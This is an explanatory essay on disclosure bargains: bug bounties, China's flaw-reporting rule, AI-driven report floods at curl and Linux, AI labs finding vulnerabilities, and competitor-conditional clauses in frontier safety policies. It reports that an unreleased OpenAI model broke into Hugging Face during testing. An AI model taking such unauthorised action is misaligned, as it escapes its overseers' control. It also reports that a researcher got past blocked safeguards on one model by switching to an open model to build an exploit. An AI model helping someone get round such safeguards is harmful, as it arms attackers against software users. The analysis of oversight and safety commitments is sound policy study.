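Vendors responded by paying for private reports. These payments, called bug bounties, raise the payoff from cooperating (R). Apple's top award rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025. A bounty can be lower than a broker's price and still compete with it, because a broker usually wants a reliable exploit, which takes much more work than describing a bug, and may pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public. A finder who sells to a broker also gives up public credit, which helps in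 getting jobs, and can't know what the buyer will do with the exploit.

Most flaws have no such buyer. A government will pay for a way into phones and browsers, but is unlikely to pay for a crash in an obscure image library. The market therefore diverts a small share of reports from vendors, though these are probably among the most dangerous.

### China's reporting rule and Log4j

China has changed the bargain by law. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publication before a patch exists and forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry often learns of a flaw in a Chinese product before there is a patch, and users cannot make the ministry keep the flaw secret or share in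 the risk.

Two months after the rules took effect, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of Java programs. Chen reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on November 24, 2021. Exploit code was circulating by December 9, before most users had the fix. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry.

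Chen had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure. The 48-hour duty applies to a product's maker, and Alibaba didn't make Log4j, so the ministry seems to have punished the company for something the written duty did not clearly cover. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry about any serious flaw they find, even in someone else's product.

In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how reports can pass from the ministry to bodies linked to China's Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state groups were using previously unknown flaws more often. This is plausible, but the timing alone can't prove it.

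The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required vulnerability reports within 24 hours since September 11, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*. This duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the state does not collect a stock of flaws that attackers have not found.

### The flood of reports

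AI first strained the bargain by making it easy to report flaws that didn't exist. The free data-transfer tool curl runs on billions of devices and is maintained by a small team. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. The project paid bounties, so anyone could have a chatbot write a convincing report and hope to collect one.

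Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat, according to the Linux news site LWN. curl closed its bounty program on February 1, 2026. A vendor can threaten to ignore a bad reporter, but the threat has little effect on someone who can return the next day under another name, as spammers did with dial-up accounts.

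In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

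Good reports take more work than bad ones. At a confirmation rate of 15%, maintainers have to investigate six or seven detailed, plausible reports to find one vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day by May. For several days in October, about ten a day arrived, according to his weekly letter of October 24, 2026. The project had published 45 vulnerabilities by mid-September and had at least 20 more on the way, according to his letter of September 18, 2026. In May its developers had expected 55 for the whole year.

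curl's maintainers responded by refusing reports altogether for a month. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the project announced that it would handle none from July 1 to August 3. The rules of the international CVE program, which gives each published vulnerability an identifying number, require an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases, but no such case arose. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes maintainers who felt relieved and had time to write code again.

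Stenberg had kept supporting paying customers during the break, but no new company signed up, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected somebody else to pay for the maintenance, since they get curl for free. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

In October curl began requiring reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, keeping only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had ranked below high. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that outsiders would help check the fixes, but admitted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, which is worse for curl's users. The project could not just ignore minor flaws, because under the CVE program's appeals process someone else would then assign them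 CVE numbers.

The Linux kernel's developers made a similar change. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools and reporting them to a private list where nobody could see the duplicates. Such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the kernel's current documentation, reporters should treat flaws found with AI as public and send them straight to the developers responsible. Several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, according to the documentation as reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'*.

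Bounties also shrank elsewhere. The Internet Bug Bounty, which a group of software companies funds, stopped taking submissions in March 2026 after paying out more than $1.5 million since 2012. It had spent 80% of that money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*. HackerOne, which runs the program, said that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. Node.js, a widely used JavaScript project, announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it could no longer pay finders as a result.

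### AI companies as finders

AI companies now find flaws in large numbers themselves. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows the progress of its own search as of November 2, 2026.

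| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws. Some of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, so thousands had not reached maintainers.

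The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but a maintainer may judge the same kind of finding differently. After Anthropic found a severe flaw in curl, the project joined Anthropic's free scanning service and received 45 findings that the firms had not reviewed. According to Stenberg's letter of November 14, 2026, curl had by then confirmed five of them (11%) as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. The share confirmed among curl's reports in general that spring was somewhat higher.

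Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes terms meant to reduce the burden on maintainers. A human researcher generally reviews each finding before Anthropic reports it, the report includes a suggested patch where possible, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. Anthropic initially followed the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Its Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model. Earlier agreements with these partners required confidentiality, but in May 2026 Anthropic let them publish the flaws they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

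OpenAI published its own disclosure policy in June 2025. The company's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that the practice would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. At that time, OpenAI set no default deadline. It generally does not take part in bounty programs, and it reserves the right, in some circumstances, to tell third parties or the public about a flaw without the vendor's consent.

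### How long a flaw stays private

A long embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the vendor works on a fix. Two studies from 2017 suggest that this used to be a fair assumption. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors hadn't known about. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% were independently found by someone else within a year.

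At a steady rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. At 20% a year, it is about 5%. If AI gave others a 50% chance of finding the flaw every 30 days, the chance that it stayed private for 90 days would be only 12.5%. Nobody has published a reliable current rate, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve.

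Attackers also need less information than before. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of software for the OCaml programming language, published a fix for a flaw that could let outsiders read a web server's private files. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website received requests that tried to exploit the same kind of flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) took this as a sign that automated programs were watching for fixes. But attackers constantly scan the web for this type of flaw, so the timing could be a coincidence.

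In a test that Madhavapeddy ran, an AI agent given only a rough idea of the problem found several related flaws and produced a working exploit in under a minute. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model, because the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable had blocked the request. If a hint is enough to build an exploit, Project Zero's early announcements of which product has a flaw may now help attackers as well as the companies they are meant to warn.

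Madhavapeddy also cites an industry estimate that the average time from patch to exploitation has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days. The average is negative because attackers exploit flaws that have no patch yet, so it doesn't measure how fast they can turn a patch into an exploit. Two cases from 2026 do show attackers reacting to published information. The first attempts to exploit a flaw in the program marimo came 9 hours after disclosure, and those against another program, Langflow, came after 20 hours.

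Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. The team will publish on the set date whether or not a fix exists, except in a few cases such as flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It also dropped the 30 days it had allowed for installing patches, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

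Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten the deadline in steps. They warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still learning to patch faster. Some companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, or decide that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to fix high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. It will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

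The new policies differ in how they treat severity. Anthropic gives minor flaws more time than severe ones. To save its maintainers effort, curl makes minor flaws public at once and keeps severe ones private. Silvanovich argues for a single deadline on the grounds that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. The right deadline depends more on how quickly the vendor can patch. If a vendor can patch in 30 days, another 60 days of secrecy only prolongs the danger. If it can't, publishing after 30 days reveals the flaw to attackers who might not have found it.

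### Who still has reason to keep the bargain

A company with powerful models can keep finding flaws in open-source code without a vendor's permission, payment or praise, but it still needs the vendor to fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to report flaws privately, because they run other people's software and would face public anger if attackers used flaws that their models had exposed. But a small project has little it can withhold from them, so the generous terms in Anthropic's policy, such as pacing its reports, last only as long as Anthropic wants to offer them.

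So far Anthropic has been more lenient than its stated policy. By November 2026 it still had not published some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This spared struggling projects, but other vendors may now expect the same treatment. Project Zero, by contrast, is making publication automatic, which keeps the threat credible but sometimes exposes users to an unpatched flaw.

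Threatening to publish a flaw by a deadline works only if the people responsible for the software can fix it faster. Microsoft can assign more engineers as the deadline approaches, but a volunteer who already works every evening can't speed up much and loses no revenue when a flaw becomes public. curl's maintainers were happier during the month they stopped taking vulnerability reports than when they were dealing with reporters. In a repeated game, cooperation can't last if one side is better off without the relationship. The maintainers started accepting reports again anyway, mainly, it seems, because they feel responsible for their users.

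Valsorda goes further and argues that maintainers no longer owe reporters special treatment, since maintainers and attackers can run the same models that reporters use. The argument is stronger for flaws that many people find on the same day than for rare ones that only the best models can find. Valsorda expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months, so even a rare finding might not stay rare for long. Secrecy still helps when it keeps a ready-made exploit from less capable attackers, which is presumably why curl keeps its most severe flaws private.

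Maintainers are now short of time to decide which reports are real and fix those flaws without breaking anything else. A finder who does some of that work gives them a new reason to cooperate. Anthropic offers suggested patches and free scans, but when its 45 findings about curl arrived in one large file, Stenberg still had to sort them into the project's tracker, partly by hand.

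## AI safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Someone who finds a software flaw can pressure the vendor by threatening to publish it. Companies that build advanced AI have no comparable leverage over one another, and they make most of their safety promises to the public rather than to each other. Some of these promises still depend on what competitors do.

Frontier developers, which train some of the world's most capable AI models, make such promises in their frontier safety policies. These published rules set out which safeguards a model needs given its capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model has High capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has safeguards against misuse. A model has Critical capability if, for example, it can enable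 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Halting development puts an AI developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue. Several developers have therefore written clauses that make their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Some of these clauses let a developer relax its commitments when a competitor is careless, and others require it to do more when competitors are careful.

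### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, paired levels of capability with required safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) summarizes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

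Anthropic adjusted the details several times before it changed the promise. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, but also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Two months later it stopped requiring its level-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. No competitor or regulator had to agree to these changes. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

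The larger change came on February 24, 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the two lists is easiest to see for AI that can automate AI research, where Anthropic could complete its entire plan and still not meet its own recommendation. It recommends that a developer of such AI be able to argue strongly that nobody, including state-backed hackers and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also be able to argue that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyze all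 critical development work, assess its models' alignment, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept a conditional version of the old promise in an appendix on competitors. The wording below is from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

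| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
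| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

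A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the rate they would without much help from AI. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

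Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to produce such a doubling, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it.

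A company whose researchers had merely become twice as productive would therefore be far below the threshold. The February wording could be read to mean that such a doubling was enough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this on its policy page in April and ruled that reading out. In July it narrowed the definition again, so that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level.

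The first scenario is harder to enter than to leave. The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Delaying also shrinks the lead. Anthropic does not define "soon", but if it means within six months, a company nine months ahead might have to delay for only about three months before a competitor was six months behind.

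The second scenario depends on every relevant competitor. If three are close to building a highly capable model and Anthropic is 80% confident in each one's safety measures, it is only 51% confident in all three, assuming those judgments are independent. That is not strong evidence. One careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from this duty, however careful the others are.

General upleveling is easier to trigger, because it needs only one competitor and does not require a highly capable model. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If this monitoring is significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match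 it. The test compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, so an expensive safeguard can qualify.

None of the three scenarios requires Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and since April it has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it sees fit, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

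### Clauses that let a developer relax

OpenAI's framework has a section, 4.3, on what it calls marginal risk. It covers the case in which another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

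1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
3. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition restrains OpenAI less than it seems to, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once one is widely available. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the competitor's conduct gets worse. The third condition prevents two developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards by citing each other, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum standard. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy this condition with only slightly better ones.

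The wording may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. During testing, one of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both problems arose from OpenAI's own models rather than a competitor's carelessness, so they offer little evidence about how OpenAI would use section 4.3.

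Anthropic can also argue from marginal risk. Even if it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may proceed partly because its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of proceeding and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's regular published assessment of its models. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible officer decide. More people can block a bad decision under this procedure than under OpenAI's three conditions, but it does not require Anthropic to stay safer than the competitor it cites.

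A year before Anthropic, Google DeepMind drew a similar distinction in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar safeguards. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, and it did not promise to announce a decision not to adopt a safeguard.

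A developer's duties can also depend on competitors because of how it measures danger. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model's risk depended on whether it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Microsoft's framework of the same month took account of how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Under such a test, a model may stop counting as dangerous once a competitor releases one that can do the same things, without the developer having to announce that it has relaxed a rule.

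Parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies use fixed baselines that a competitor's release cannot change. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in biology with the help available from 2021 tools. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The clauses sort as follows by what happens when competitors are careless or careful.

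| Clause | If competitors are careless | If competitors are careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | May relax, on three conditions | No change |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | May not adopt some safeguards | More reason to adopt them |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | May proceed, with extra approval | Harder to use the argument |
| Anthropic, strong competitors | No duty to match or delay | Must match them or delay |
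| Anthropic, general upleveling | No change | Must try to match better safeguards |
| Anthropic in the lead | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

The last scenario turns on how close competitors are to building a highly capable model, not on how they behave.

### What a careless competitor loses

A clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards could in principle deter competitors from cutting theirs. A company that cut its safeguards to release a model sooner would lose some of its head start once OpenAI relaxed its own.

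But OpenAI's third condition requires it to remain more careful than the competitor, so the competitor keeps part of its advantage. This protects the public from a race to the bottom but weakens OpenAI's threat to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI also says only that it might relax them, so a competitor can't be sure it will respond at all.

Anthropic's clause on strong competitors comes closest to reciprocity. Anthropic holds back only if the others are careful, so it can respond to a careless competitor by dropping its own restraint. This matters only to a competitor that would do better if everyone held back than if everyone raced. A company that doubts the danger, or expects to win the race, may do at least as well if everyone races. For that company, P is no lower than R, and compliance isn't worthwhile however patient the company is.

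The clause also penalizes careful competitors. When one company's carelessness releases Anthropic from its duty, every competitor loses the benefit of Anthropic's restraint. Mail operators could refuse mail from a single offending server, but an AI developer can't speed up against only one competitor.

A company is probably most tempted to defect around the threshold where the clause takes effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes Anthropic to be claiming, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will expect a delay to hurt it most just as its models start to take over the research.

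The clause may be more useful as reassurance than as a threat. Some developers may want to be careful but fear that a competitor will undercut them. If each promised to be careful as long as all the others were, none would gain by being the first to cut corners. However, companies that made this promise could all stay careless, each waiting for evidence that the others had changed. OpenAI's section 4.3 does not complete such an exchange of promises, because it does not commit OpenAI to do more when Anthropic does more.

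The upleveling clause binds only Anthropic, so it doesn't penalize a competitor that ignores Anthropic's better safeguards. Pressure on competitors has to come from outsiders, such as job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

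This account comes from an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can work elsewhere. This dependence is between a company and its staff rather than between competitors, and it may weaken as AI automates research. Under the first of Anthropic's two tests, the threshold is met when models could replace the company's whole research staff, and by then those employees would put much less pressure on the company by threatening to leave.

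### Who can check the trigger

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It would need to know about competitors' unreleased models as well as the ones they sell, and about internal safeguards that competitors may keep secret for good reasons. The policy requires "clear" or "strong" evidence, so Anthropic has no duty to delay when it remains unsure.

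Even honest public statements from a competitor might not be enough to tell whether it has a highly capable model, because developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, measured against a somewhat different baseline. If OpenAI's research were progressing at three times the 2024 pace, the company could truthfully report that it had not reached its Critical level, although it might already have a highly capable model by Anthropic's definition.

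Anthropic alone decides whether a scenario applies. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide on development and deployment, and the responsible officer interprets the policy. Both work for the company that a delay would hurt. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These employees may be the best check available, since they know what the company's models can do, but they know far less about its competitors.

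A competitor that wanted to copy Anthropic's clause also couldn't see whether Anthropic had kept its commitments on models used only inside the company. An unreleased model could stay hidden for months, and a breach that goes unnoticed for that long is hard to deter.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic defended the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare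 for.

The argument can be right about one company and still lead to a bad result when every company uses it. Suppose again that a disaster would cost each party 100 and that breaching would gain it 2. If each of five developers adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, each expects to lose 1 from its own breach and gain 2, so each goes ahead. Together they raise the chance by five points, so each expects to lose 5 while gaining only 2. Anthropic recognizes this and says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Until that happens, its policy still lets it act on this calculation.

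Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected in October 2026 that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a developer cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for complying with regulation, which contained nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California AI law when such laws were unpopular.

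Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. They don't replace the old pledge, though, because Anthropic made them one at a time, whereas a promise made in advance is meant to hold even when the company would rather not keep it.

The timing of the change gives the critics some support. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an existing threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic was revising the policy as its models approached one of the policy's limits. But crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals, and it was already publishing reports of that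 kind.

Someone at Anthropic had anticipated the complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release. The post noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Its author admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

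Anthropic changed the rule openly and had reserved the right to do so, which weakens the charge that it broke a promise. But reserving that right also made the promise less binding than it sounded. Anyone who relied on the promise to pause, such as an employee who joined because of it, was relying on Anthropic continuing to want to keep it.

The repeated game suggests another reading of the dispute, in which the 2023 pledge never rested on reciprocity. Competitors would have gained time and customers if Anthropic had paused, and they had nothing to withhold from it if it broke its word. The pledge rested instead on Anthropic's fear of a catastrophe and on its reputation with staff, customers and governments. Competitors' conduct still mattered because it made a pause more damaging to Anthropic and less useful, so the pledge could become unattractive even if nobody cheated.

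On this view, the pledge could have survived careless competitors if outsiders had made the penalty for dropping it large enough. There is little sign that investors imposed one. Eight months later, by Mowshowitz's account of the share filing, Anthropic was profitable and had about $131 billion on hand. But most investors may never have cared about the pledge, and the company's accounts would not show a loss of trust among staff or officials.

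Under Appendix A, Anthropic's restraint depends partly on its competitors' restraint, which was not true under the old pledge. In exchange, Anthropic gave up the only version of the promise that would have required it to stop while a careless competitor continued. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on whether competitors reciprocate, which they can do only if they can show Anthropic convincing evidence of their own safety measures.

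### Anthropic's November 2026 finding

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months, when Anthropic disclosed on November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its share filing, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the pace of the company's research.

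Outsiders had been moving towards the same conclusion. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against this, according to Zinner. Cotra judged on November 6 that the company seemed to have crossed it. Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met, despite having adopted a narrower definition in July.

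The finding did not automatically put Anthropic in the lead as Appendix A defines it. That scenario requires that Anthropic has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and that there is clear evidence no competitor will soon have one.

The first requirement is ambiguous because "highly capable" describes a model, whereas Anthropic's finding concerned a rate of progress. One could argue that no highly capable model existed yet, and the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them. The more natural reading is that such models were close, since Anthropic intends the threshold to match its definition of highly capable models, and it would be odd to declare the threshold met based on models it did not expect for years.

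The second requirement was probably not met. Anthropic had published no clear evidence that its competitors were far behind, and its warning to investors that it could lose to them suggests that it was not confident of a long lead. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This suggests that Anthropic has a lead, since it believes it knows something useful that its competitors do not, but the lead may be short, since it also believes they could use the knowledge. The redactions keep outsiders from judging how large any lead is.

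The scenario for competitors with strong safety measures probably did not apply either. It would have required strong evidence that every competitor close to a highly capable model had contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI, an obvious example of such a competitor, had admitted in August that it had not been running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made the monitoring mandatory for its strongest models, but a competitor would need more evidence than that to conclude that the risk was contained.

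That would leave Anthropic in the situation Appendix A does not cover, where at least one competitor may be close behind and there is no strong evidence that all competitors are careful. Nothing in the appendix would then require Anthropic to slow down. Its own plans for security, logging and testing would still apply, and it would have to obtain a full outside review if it published a heavily redacted Risk Report covering a highly capable model.

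Anthropic may see its position differently. In the November 10 filing it said it was still evaluating the implications of the finding, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. On November 30 it delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But the policy leaves Anthropic free to delay a model for any reason, so the delay alone does not show whether the company thought it was in the lead.

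## Sharing safety findings and testing one another's models

Applying Anthropic's conditional clauses requires evidence about competitors' safety measures, much of which competitors keep private. Since 2023, however, AI companies have promised several times to share safety information with one another, governments or outside evaluators. These promises come closer to mutual dependence than a pledge to the public does, because a company that receives useful findings would lose them if the others stopped sharing.

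### The 2023 White House pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a system to check whether companies kept their promises.

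Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

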